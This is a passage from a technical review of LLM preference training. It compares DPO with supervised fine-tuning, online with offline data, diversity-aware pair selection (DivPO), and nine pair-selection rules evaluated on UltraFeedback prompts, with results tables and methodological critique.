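The second expectation is exactly zero. It equals the sum of $\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ over all responses, and since the probabilities always sum to 1, their gradients sum to 0. Lowering the log-probability of random samples from the model has no effect on average, because the model produces each response in proportion to its probability. The remaining term is the supervised fine-tuning gradient multiplied by $\beta/2$. The next term in the expansion adds a penalty for moving away from the reference model.

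Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, prove a closely related result about SPIN, which also treats supervised answers as chosen and the model's own samples as rejected. Replacing the log-sigmoid in the loss with a linear function makes the expected gradients of SPIN and supervised fine-tuning identical, whatever the size of the margins.

The theorem of Pan and colleagues does require small margins. It approximates $\sigma(-m)$ as $1/2-m/4$, which is accurate near zero but gives −0.25 at a margin of 3, where the true weight is 0.05. Margins of that size are common even at $\beta=0.1$. Once the weights differ between pairs, the rejected responses no longer cancel. The theorem also requires the rejected response to be a random sample, drawn independently of the chosen one. It does not apply to most online DPO, where a reward model selects both responses from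 the same fresh batch and the worst becomes the rejected one.

Pan and colleagues tested the prediction on Tülu-3-8B-SFT with the best responses from their UltraFeedback pool. The last row comes from their ordinary DPO experiment, which paired the same chosen responses with fixed rejected ones.

| Training | AlpacaEval 2 | MMLU | IFEval | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 35.8 | 61.6 | 74.1 | 57.1 | 79.5 |
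| DPO, rejected responses from the current model | 37.6 | 62.0 | 74.5 | 58.0 | 79.7 |
| DPO, fixed worst responses rejected | 36.5 | 64.8 | 77.4 | 62.2 | 80.4 |

The results in the first two rows are close, as the theorem predicts, though DPO does slightly better on every test. On Open Assistant 2, the win rates were 19.0% with DPO and 18.7% with supervised fine-tuning. The last row weakens the broader conclusion that DPO learns mainly from the chosen responses. With the same chosen responses, using fixed bad responses as the rejected ones scored about 3 to 4 points higher on MMLU, IFEval and TruthfulQA than using the model's current output. Drawing rejected responses from the current model therefore doesn't by itself explain why online DPO often works well.

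### Adding some of the model's own responses

Pan and colleagues also mixed on-policy rejected responses into a fixed dataset. When the chosen responses were the best available, making 10% of the data on-policy raised the length-controlled win rate from 34.5% to 39.4%. With poor chosen responses, the same change raised it only from 25.8% to 27.7%. Using 20% gave almost the same results as 10%.

They conclude that on-policy data amplifies the benefit of good chosen responses but can't replace them. The direction of the result supports this, though the size of the second gain is uncertain. The starting figure of 25.8% is listed with a mean chosen score of −4.18, but their main results list it for a dataset with a mean of −4.90. The dataset with a mean of −4.18 scored 26.7%, and the gain is only one point when measured from that score.

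The first gain, nearly five points, is hard to reconcile with their claim that rejected responses matter little, because varying the quality of the rejected response had changed scores by at most 2.9 points. Perhaps a model learns what to stop doing from its own mistakes. That would fit Huang and Goyal's good results with same-source pairs and Wang and colleagues' good results with self-generated safety data. In programming, however, Cai and colleagues found that a smaller model's mistakes worked better than the student's own. The gain was also uneven across benchmarks, with GSM8K rising from 80.8 to 82.2 and TruthfulQA falling from 58.6 to 56.7.

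### How fresh the data needs to be

In fully online DPO, the current model generates both responses, and a reward model labels them. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares settings that differ only in how often the generating model receives the latest weights. The model keeps its initial weights throughout in the offline setting, receives new ones after every training update in the fully online setting, and receives them every 5, 10 or 100 updates in the settings in between.

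All their runs started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For general instructions, they used real user prompts and paired the responses that one reward model scored highest and lowest. Two GPT-4 models judged the results.

| Weights passed to the generator | AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4-1106 | AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4o | Arena-Hard, GPT-4-1106 | Arena-Hard, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 27.3% | 21.3% | 32.0 | 27.8 |
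| Never (offline) | 53.2% | 38.3% | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| Every 10 updates | 81.6% | 59.4% | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| Every 5 updates | 78.7% | 60.7% | 58.5 | 49.8 |
| Every update (online) | 83.1% | 60.1% | 62.8 | 50.4 |

The offline model was far behind the others, while those with a delay of 5 or 10 updates mostly matched the fully online one. The exception was Arena-Hard with GPT-4o as judge, where the model with a delay of 10 scored about 7 points lower than the fully online one. In mathematics, where a program checks the answers, fully online training did no better than a delay of 100 updates. Accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, was 47.4% before training, 53.7% with offline DPO and 58.9% with a delay of 100.

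Responses therefore don't seem to need to come from the very latest version of the model, but it helps if they come from one that has already improved. Later responses are both better and closer to what the final model will produce, so the gain could come from higher-quality chosen responses or from better coverage. Lanchantin and colleagues did not hold the chosen responses' scores fixed, so their results fit both explanations. The gap of more than 20 points between the two judges on AlpacaEval also suggests that part of the gain depends on one judge's preferences.

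Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, compared training on new data with repeated training on the same data. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback prompts, with two responses to each prompt and labels from ArmoRM. The offline model made three passes over the pairs from the first round, while the online model generated new pairs for each of its three rounds. The offline model reached a length-controlled win rate of 41.3%. The online model reached 39.8% after its first round, 43.2% after the second and 45.4% after the third.

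Training on new pairs clearly worked better than repeating the same ones. However, the online model also saw three times as many different pairs. A fairer control would generate three sets of pairs from the initial model and train on one set at a time. If that reached 45%, the benefit would come from having more distinct pairs, not from their freshness. The online model also did better only on some tests. On TruthfulQA, it scored 55.5, while the offline model scored 57.2.

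### Coverage that improves during training

Kim and colleagues offer a theoretical reason to expect better coverage from online training. They describe each response by a list of features and ask whether the sampled responses vary along the same features as the target policy's. Their coverage constant $C$ is the smallest number such that, in every direction of feature space, the target policy's variance is at most $C$ times the sampling policy's. If the target policy's responses differ widely in how much evidence they give but the sampling policy's hardly differ, $C$ is large and a random pair of sampled responses provides little information about the value of evidence.

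Offline training keeps the initial $C$ throughout. Online training needs a first batch large enough to learn something, but the updated model then has better coverage, so the next batch tells it more. To come within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the target, the required numbers of labelled pairs are roughly

$$n_{\text{offline}}\approx\frac{C}{\varepsilon^2},\qquad n_{\text{online}}\approx\max\!\left(\frac{R^2}{\varepsilon^2},\;C\log\frac{R}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

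where $R$ is an upper limit on the distance between the starting policy and the target. With $C=1{,}000$, $R=4$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, and leaving out constants, offline training needs about 100,000 pairs and online training about 3,700. The offline figure is a lower bound for the worst case, so no offline method can avoid it there.

The proof assumes a simple class of policies, preferences that follow the Bradley-Terry model, and a labeller that applies it without bias. The experiments show the steady improvement that the proof predicts, but Kim and colleagues did not measure coverage, so higher-quality chosen responses could have produced the same curves.

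The theory also supports deliberately varying the responses. Kim and colleagues prove that two rounds are enough, whatever the initial coverage, if half of the samples come from a fixed distribution designed to spread evenly over the features. Constructing that distribution requires solving an optimisation problem over all possible responses for every prompt, and their language-model experiments do not use it.

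### What the labeller adds

Fresh responses need labels before they can be used for training, so part of the benefit may come from the reward model that supplies them. Swamy and colleagues find this puzzling, because a reward model trained on the same preference pairs as offline DPO contains no information beyond those pairs, and sampling from the policy adds none either. They prove that online and offline training have the same solution under ideal conditions, when the reward model and the policy can express the same set of preferences.

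To find out why practice differs, they trained Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO, the same preference pairs and the same starting model for both the online and offline runs. They found evidence against several explanations, including that online training works only because it stays closer to the reference model. The explanation that best fit their results is that judging a summary is easier than writing one. A reward model can learn a fairly simple rule for judging summaries from limited data, and online training then searches only for policies that score well under that rule.

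This account fits their setup better than it fits the other two comparisons. Lanchantin and colleagues and Kim and colleagues used reward models trained on other data to label both the online and offline pairs. In their experiments, each new batch added information about preferences, and the offline models received less of it.

The labeller can also make online training worse. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) uses a weak language model to label pairs for Qwen2.5-3B. Training on a fixed dataset consistently beat training on the model's own new responses. The paper attributes this to the weak model's training data, which resembles the fixed dataset but not the new responses. New responses therefore help only to the extent that the labeller can judge them. Even with a good reward model, using every new pair may not be best. Deng and colleagues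 improved online DPO by discarding three quarters of its pairs.

### Diverse Preference Optimization

A model that trains on its own outputs can also become less varied, and the next round of training data then becomes less varied too. Lanchantin and colleagues address this problem in separate work, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Preference Optimization*, which introduces a selection rule called DivPO. It keeps the DPO loss and changes only the choice of pairs:

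1. Sample $N$ responses to a prompt and score them with a reward model.
2. Form a high group from the responses whose rewards lie in the top $\rho$ per cent of the range between the lowest and highest reward, and a low group from those in the bottom $\rho$ per cent.
3. Choose the most unusual response in the high group, and reject the most typical one in the low group.

Suppose six stories have rewards of 8.0, 7.6, 7.0, 5.0, 4.5 and 4.0. With $\rho=25$, the high group contains the first three and the low group the last three. If the story scoring 7.0 is the most unusual in the high group and the story scoring 5.0 is the most typical in the low group, DivPO pairs them. Ordinary best-against-worst selection, which is the case $\rho=0$, would pair 8.0 with 4.0. DivPO therefore favors an unusual answer, but its chosen story scores one point lower and the margin falls from 4 points to 2.

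Lanchantin and colleagues measure how unusual a response is by its probability under the model, how rare its words are among the other candidates, or a judge model's assessment.

In the first DivPO experiment, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct generated people, each with a first name, a city of birth and an occupation. Before training, more than 10% of them were named Astrid. The table shows the share of distinct values among 10,000 outputs, counting only those correctly formatted and averaged over the three attributes. The DivPO rows use word rarity as the diversity criterion.

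| Training | Distinct values | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.1% | 0.141 |
| Offline DPO | 20.4% | 0.142 |
| Online DPO | 8.5% | 0.139 |
| Offline DivPO | 45.0% | 0.139 |
| Online DivPO | 54.1% | 0.141 |

DivPO made the outputs far more varied with almost no loss of reward. The improvement over the untrained model is larger than it looks, because only 46% of that model's outputs had the correct format, and the share of distinct values tends to be higher in a smaller sample. But the task suits the method unusually well. Every correctly formatted answer received the same training reward, so favoring varied answers didn't mean accepting worse ones, and the selection criterion was almost the same as the test metric.

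The second task was to list five words for a story with a given title. With $\rho=30$ and probability as the criterion, DivPO produced 74.6% more distinct words than DPO, but its average reward was 6.4% lower. For the title "The Eyes of the World", 16 lists from the DPO model contained 31 distinct words, and "witness" appeared 11 times. The DivPO lists contained 58 distinct words and had the same average reward.

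When the original Llama model wrote full stories from these lists, the trade-off was clearer. Stories from the DPO lists had 708 distinct words and a reward of 0.164, while those from DivPO lists with $\rho=30$ had 814 and 0.160. At $\rho=50$ the figures were 921 and 0.153, a lower reward than with lists from the untrained model. Lanchantin and colleagues tested DivPO only on creative tasks, so their results do not show whether varied candidates improve instruction following in general.

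### Varied data and varied outputs

A diverse training dataset does not necessarily produce a model with diverse outputs. A dataset with the best of 200 responses to each of 60,000 prompts covers a wide range of topics and styles, but it may consistently favour one kind of answer to any given prompt. DPO encourages unusual answers only if they are more common among the chosen responses than among the rejected ones, regardless of how many the dataset contains. DivPO works because it places unusual answers mainly among the chosen responses.

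Ordinary preference training tends to do the opposite. The optimal RLHF policy multiplies each response's reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$. With $\beta=0.1$, a reward advantage of 0.2 raises a response's probability relative to its rival's by a factor of about 7.4. Online training can compound this if each round uses the latest model as its new reference. Kim and colleagues point out that $K$ such rounds multiply the reward by $K$, so the factor is about 400 after three rounds, and the policy eventually produces only the highest-scoring response. In their experiments, REBEL, which updates its reference this way, peaked at a win rate of 43.8% in the third round and fell to 42.9% by the fifth. Their online DPO kept the original reference model and was still improving when training ended after three rounds.

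AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard cannot detect this narrowing because they score only one answer per prompt. A model could give nearly the same answer every time and still score well. The loss may show up later, when the developer samples from the narrower model to build more preference data. If training halves the spread of rewards for a prompt, the best of 16 responses drops from 1.77 to 0.88 original standard deviations above the mean. Finding a response as far above the mean as before would take thousands of samples.

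## Selection rules compared on the same prompts

Most of the studies so far used different prompts, response models and judges, so we cannot rank the rules for choosing pairs from their results. Melikidze and colleagues compared nine rules on the same UltraFeedback prompts, with the same 30 candidate responses to each prompt and the same starting model.

### How the pipeline works

Their pipeline, ActiveUltraFeedback, starts with no preference pairs and works through about 60,000 prompts in batches of 64. Each batch goes through five steps:

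1. Thirty models, with 0.5 to 671 billion parameters, respond to every prompt.
2. A reward model predicts the score of each response and estimates how uncertain the prediction is.
3. The selection rule picks two of the 30 responses.
4. A judge, Qwen3-235B, grades both, and the one with the higher grade becomes the chosen response.
5. The reward model trains on the new pairs together with earlier ones.

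The reward model has 20 small networks on top of one frozen language model. The average of their outputs is the predicted reward $r$, and their standard deviation $s$ measures the uncertainty. This gives each response a lower bound $\underline r=r-ks$ and an upper bound $\overline r=r+ks$, where $k$ is 1 or 2. The highest and lowest plausible probabilities that response $a$ beats response $b$ are then

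$$\overline p(a\succ b)=\sigma(\overline r_a-\underline r_b),\qquad \underline p(a\succ b)=\sigma(\underline r_a-\overline r_b)$$

The judge grades each response from 1 to 5 on UltraFeedback's four criteria. The pipeline averages the possible grades, weighted by the probability the judge assigns to each, so a 60% probability of a 5 and a 40% probability of a 4 produce a score of 4.6. This avoids ties between good responses. When the judge wrote down a single grade instead, 14.7% of comparisons were ties.

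### The nine rules

Suppose the bounds for four responses are 3.5 to 4.5 for A, 3 to 4 for B, −1 to 3 for C, and −1.5 to −0.5 for D. A and B are good, D is bad, and the quality of C is very uncertain. The table shows which pair each rule would pick, assuming the judge agrees with the predictions.

| Rule | How it selects the pair | Responses judged per prompt | Pair in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
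| Random | Any two responses | 2 | Any |
| UltraFeedback | The best of four random responses and a random one of the other three | 4 | A and any other |
| MaxMin | The responses that the judge scores highest and lowest | 30 | A and D |
| DeltaQwen | Qwen 3 32B always chosen over Qwen 3 0.6B | 0 | Depends on the source |
| InfoMax | The pair with the widest range from $\underline p$ to $\overline p$ | 2 | C and D |
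| Double Thompson Sampling (DTS) | Draws a random score within each response's bounds and takes the highest, then redraws until a different response comes first | 2 | A and B |
| MaxMinLCB | The response with the best worst-case chance of winning, and its most dangerous rival | 2 | A and B |
| Double Reversed Thompson Sampling (DRTS) | The highest response in one random draw and the lowest in another | 2 | Usually A and D |
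| DeltaUCB | The pair with the highest $\overline p$ | 2 | A and D |

InfoMax picks C and D because the probability that C is better could be from 38% to 99%. For A and D the range is only 98% to 99.8%, so the reward model would learn almost nothing from a label.

InfoMax, DTS and MaxMinLCB come from research on dueling bandits, the problem of finding the best option through paired comparisons. DTS and MaxMinLCB soon concentrate on the strongest responses. This is an efficient way to find the best one, but it produces pairs in which both responses are good. Melikidze and colleagues designed DRTS and DeltaUCB to look for pairs with a large gap in quality instead, following the delta learning hypothesis.

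### Results after DPO

Melikidze and colleagues trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT with DPO on each dataset and tested it on GSM8K, IFEval, TruthfulQA and AlpacaEval 2. They also trained a separate reward model on each dataset, starting from the same 8-billion-parameter model, and tested it on RewardBench 2. The gains below are increases over the starting model on a scale from 0 to 1. The chosen scores and gaps are averages calculated from the judge's scores.

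| Rule | Chosen score | Gap | DPO gain, four tests | DPO gain without AlpacaEval 2 | Reward-model gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaQwen | 4.55 | 1.63 | 0.137 | 0.077 | 0.100 |
| DRTS | 4.75 | 2.78 | 0.127 | 0.083 | 0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | 4.71 | 2.59 | 0.120 | 0.067 | 0.339 |
| MaxMin | 4.93 | 3.32 | 0.111 | 0.052 | 0.318 |
| Random | 4.52 | 0.96 | 0.046 | 0.036 | 0.278 |
| UltraFeedback | 4.75 | 0.94 | 0.036 | 0.025 | 0.287 |
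| DTS | 4.86 | 0.27 | 0.023 | 0.019 | 0.224 |
| InfoMax | 3.67 | 0.51 | 0.016 | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| MaxMinLCB | 4.86 | 0.18 | 0.016 | 0.013 | 0.230 |

DPO produced at least twice as large a gain with each of the four rules that select for a large gap as with random selection, and a smaller gain than random selection with the three dueling-bandit rules. The same two groups ranked highest and lowest on three other sets of prompts, where the gains were 0.124 to 0.149 with DeltaQwen, 0.033 to 0.052 with random selection, and at most 0.020 with the dueling-bandit rules.

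AlpacaEval 2 accounts for 51% to 65% of the total gain for each of the top four rules. DeltaQwen leads DRTS only because of this test, as DRTS is slightly ahead on the other three. Most of the remaining gain comes from TruthfulQA. No rule gained more than 0.055 on GSM8K or IFEval, where random selection gained 0.024 and 0.028 respectively. The advantage of a large gap is therefore much clearer on AlpacaEval 2 and TruthfulQA than on GSM8K and IFEval.

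### Noise and tuning

Melikidze and colleagues estimated the noise by repeating the experiment with five random seeds for DRTS and DeltaUCB, keeping the responses and judge scores fixed. The average DPO gain was 0.114 for DRTS and 0.101 for DeltaUCB, each with a standard deviation of 0.006. Both are lower than the gains of 0.127 and 0.120 in the main comparison.

Tuning is a likely reason for the difference. For each rule that uses the pipeline's reward model, the researchers tried 12 combinations of settings and kept the one with the best benchmark results. Even if all 12 were equally good, the best would score about 0.01 above the average by chance. Random selection, MaxMin and the UltraFeedback rule do not use the reward model, so the researchers did not tune them this way.

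Averaged over five seeds, DRTS is level with MaxMin and DeltaUCB is slightly behind, although MaxMin has only a single run. DRTS and DeltaUCB still beat random selection by at least nine standard deviations, so noise can't explain their advantage.

### Gap, chosen quality and uncertainty

Across the nine rules, the DPO gain correlates at 0.87 with the average gap and at 0.28 with the average chosen score. Pan and colleagues found almost the reverse. The results are compatible because different properties varied in each study. Here, the gaps range from 0.18 to 3.32, but eight of the nine rules have chosen scores between 4.52 and 4.93, which leaves little room for chosen quality to affect the gain. In Pan and colleagues' data, even the smallest average gap was clear.

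Two comparisons come close to isolating the effect of the gap. DeltaQwen and random selection have almost the same chosen score, but DeltaQwen has a wider gap and gained three times as much. MaxMin and DTS also have similar chosen scores, but MaxMin's gap is 12 times as wide and it gained almost five times as much. But MaxMin gained less than DeltaQwen, even though its gap is twice as wide. These results fit the threshold account, in which a clear gap is necessary but widening it further adds little.

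The comparisons are not perfectly controlled. The judge gives nearly perfect scores to responses from many strong models, so responses with similar scores may still differ in quality. Low-scoring responses come mostly from small models, so a rule that widens the score gap between chosen and rejected responses also changes which models write the rejected ones.

Results with the UltraFeedback rule are further evidence that better candidate responses alone are not enough to increase the gain. Applying the rule to responses from the 30 newer models produced a gain of 0.036, about the same as the 0.037 from UltraFeedback's original pairs, which came from older models. The newer responses did better on AlpacaEval 2 but worse on the other three tests.

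InfoMax mostly selected responses from small, older models, whose quality varies a lot from one response to the next. Its pairs therefore have small gaps and by far the lowest chosen scores. Either could explain its poor result, so the result does not show that uncertainty is useless for DPO. DRTS and DeltaUCB also use uncertainty, but combine it with a search for large gaps. The comparison can't show how much the uncertainty estimates contribute to their success, because it has no rule that takes the predicted best and worst responses and ignores uncertainty.

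### How many labels the rules save

DRTS and DeltaUCB gave better DPO results with 5,000 to 10,000 pairs than random selection, the UltraFeedback rule or the dueling-bandit rules did with 60,000. The judge must grade 20,000 responses to produce 10,000 DRTS pairs. For 60,000 prompts, it must grade 240,000 responses under the UltraFeedback rule and 1.8 million under MaxMin. DRTS and DeltaUCB have similar DPO results to MaxMin, so their main practical advantage over it is that they need fewer grades.

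Outperforming random selection is easier than it may sound, because random selection gained only 0.046 with all 60,000 pairs, less than half of DRTS's eventual gain.

The pipeline also relies on preference data beyond its own labels, because its frozen language model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-4B, is a reward model already trained on a large collection of such data. A developer in a specialised field, where existing reward models are unreliable, may therefore need more labels to reach the same result. The pipeline also does not reduce the amount of generation per prompt, since all 30 models must respond before the rule can select a pair. Melikidze and colleagues estimate that generating the full set of responses took 600 GPU hours and judging it took another 600.

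### Why the order changes for reward models

DeltaQwen ranked first for DPO but last for reward models. This drop is robust, since DeltaQwen also ranked last for reward models on the three other sets of prompts. InfoMax was among the worst rules for DPO, but training a reward model on the data it selected produced a gain of 0.297, slightly more than random selection did.

The other differences are less certain. Over five seeds, the average reward-model gain was 0.277 for DRTS and 0.282 for DeltaUCB, about the same as the 0.278 from a single run of random selection. DeltaUCB's 0.339 in the main comparison is five standard deviations above that average. The researchers tuned the pipeline separately for DPO and for reward models, so the five-seed runs may have used settings that suited DPO better. With the other prompts, DeltaUCB beat random selection by 0.02 to 0.04, so it may have a small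 advantage. Reward models also needed more data than DPO, with about 40,000 actively selected pairs required to match training on a complete dataset built without active selection.

Melikidze and colleagues attribute the contrast to diversity. They argue that responses from two Qwen models are enough for DPO on common tasks, but that a reward model needs training on a wider range of responses. This is plausible, since RewardBench 2 tests a reward model on ranking responses that neither Qwen model wrote. Random selection, which draws about equally on all 30 models, also did well on that benchmark despite its modest gaps.

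However, the experiment does not test this explanation. The researchers counted how often each rule selected each model and reported the average scores of chosen and rejected responses, but they did not measure dispersion, for example with the Vendi score, or count topics or styles. They also did not vary diversity while keeping the gap fixed. DeltaQwen uses fewer sources than the other rules, but it is also the only rule under which a response's source always determines its label. A reward model can therefore fit the data by learning to recognise the larger Qwen model's style, which is of little use for ranking other models' responses.

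Relabelling DeltaQwen's pairs with the judge would help separate the two explanations. If the reward model then did much better, the fixed labels would be the main problem, since the number of sources would be the same.

*Less Data, Better Alignment* (2026) measures the effect of selection on diversity by comparing 1,871 selected examples with a random set of the same size. The selected set covered 184 of 200 semantic clusters and had a distinct-2 score of 0.811, compared with 187 clusters and 0.827 for the random set. Similar measurements of the responses in the nine datasets would show how narrow DeltaQwen's data is.

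The experiment with smaller pools of models comes closest to varying diversity alone, though it also changes the gap. On the three tests other than AlpacaEval 2, DRTS gained an average of 0.070 with ten models and 0.069 with all 30. On AlpacaEval 2, it gained 0.152 with ten models and 0.240 with all 30. The extra models therefore seem to help only on the test that a judge scores.

### Results with IPO and SimPO

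Melikidze and colleagues also trained models with SimPO and with IPO, a related method that aims to raise the win rate against a fixed policy. The table shows average gains on the four tests.

| Rule | DPO | IPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRTS | 0.127 | 0.158 | 0.181 |
| DeltaUCB | 0.120 | 0.126 | 0.175 |
| MaxMin | 0.111 | 0.151 | 0.148 |
| DeltaQwen | 0.137 | 0.098 | 0.145 |
| Random | 0.046 | 0.123 | 0.166 |
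| DTS | 0.023 | 0.128 | 0.103 |
| MaxMinLCB | 0.016 | 0.007 | 0.007 |

The researchers describe a significant drop for DeltaQwen with both SimPO and IPO, and again attribute it to limited diversity. But with SimPO, DeltaQwen's gain rose slightly, and it fell behind random selection only because random selection improved much more. With IPO, its gain fell, but it trails random selection only because of AlpacaEval 2. On the other three tests, DeltaQwen gained an average of 0.040 and random selection 0.027. These results are weak evidence that narrow data harms training with other methods.

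These results are better evidence that the value of a large score gap depends on the training method. Random pairs produced a larger gain with SimPO than any selection rule did with DPO. Average scores also explain less here, since DTS and MaxMinLCB have nearly the same chosen scores and gaps, but with SimPO one gained 0.103 and the other 0.007.

### One judge and one starting model

Qwen3-235B labelled the pairs for every rule except DeltaQwen and is also one of the 30 models that wrote the responses. Any bias towards its own style or that of other Qwen models would affect most of the datasets. Its labels matched human labels on 62.7% of the comparisons that people had also labelled.

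The choice of judge can greatly affect the quality of the fine-tuned models. A Skywork reward model scored higher than the judge on RewardBench 2 (0.839 versus 0.744), but in early experiments its labels produced much worse fine-tuned models. Melikidze and colleagues compared the rules with only one judge, so the order of the rules might also change with a different one.

All the DPO models and reward models started from the same Tülu model that Pan et al., Geng et al., and He et al. used, so agreement between these studies is weak evidence that their findings hold for other models.

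Curci and colleagues' results give reason to doubt that DeltaQwen's success with DPO generalizes. Their fixed model pairs included the one used for DeltaQwen, Qwen 3 32B and 0.6B, but across their pairs, DPO produced much smaller gains than it did with judge-labelled responses from many models. They did not use AlpacaEval 2, but this alone can't explain the disagreement, because DeltaQwen also beat UltraFeedback's original pairs on the other three tests in Melikidze and colleagues' study. The two studies also used different prompts and trained different models.

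Curci and colleagues also show how easily a model can identify the source. On GSM8K prompts, a simple classifier given only formatting, such as bold text and hash marks, could tell chosen from rejected responses. It scored 0.83 for one pair of models and 1.00 for another, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Models trained on fixed-pair data ranked the pairs correctly during training about 27 percentage points more often than models trained on the original data, but did worse on benchmarks.

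To test extra sources, they replaced the fixed pairs with nine models, sorted into three tiers by benchmark performance. The average gain rose from 0.55 to 1.45 points for Qwen2-1.5B, from 0.82 to 2.00 for Gemma2-2B, and from 0.15 to 0.54 for Qwen1.5-4B, but Mistral-7B did not improve. This is more direct evidence for diversity of sources than the DeltaQwen result, because neither setup used a judge. But the new models also changed the quality of the responses and the gaps between them.

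### Other comparisons with random selection

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tests active selection in online DPO, where all candidates come from the model being trained. Its rule first picks the prompts on which the model's responses have the highest entropy, then the pairs with the largest implicit margins. The paper compares this rule with random selection on four models of up to 7 billion parameters, using several reward models and GPT-5 models as judges.

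Active selection did not consistently improve win rate over random selection, and each cycle took about 20 times as long. It did sometimes prevent a collapse in accuracy on standard benchmarks. When Gemma-2B trained on harmlessness data with one of the reward models, random selection lowered its average accuracy by 9.6 points, with a standard deviation of 15.9 between runs, while active selection hardly changed it. Stronger models benefited much less.

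This is consistent with both the poor DPO results of the dueling-bandit rules and the success of DRTS and DeltaUCB. DRTS and DeltaUCB choose among 30 models of very different ability, so large gaps in quality are easy to find. Responses from a single model probably differ less, and a large implicit margin does not reliably indicate a difference in quality.

Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, report better results for a different approach to informativeness. They optimise the selection of pairs jointly across all prompts before collecting any labels. Each pair provides information about certain directions in the model's parameters, and their method allocates labels to the directions that matter most for the final policy. They prove upper and lower bounds that link this information to how far the DPO-trained policy falls short of the optimum. In experiments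 on IMDb film reviews and Anthropic HH, their method matched the performance of common selection rules with fewer labels. InfoMax scores each pair separately, so it can use many labels on the same kind of uncertainty, and its failure does not rule out methods that choose pairs jointly.
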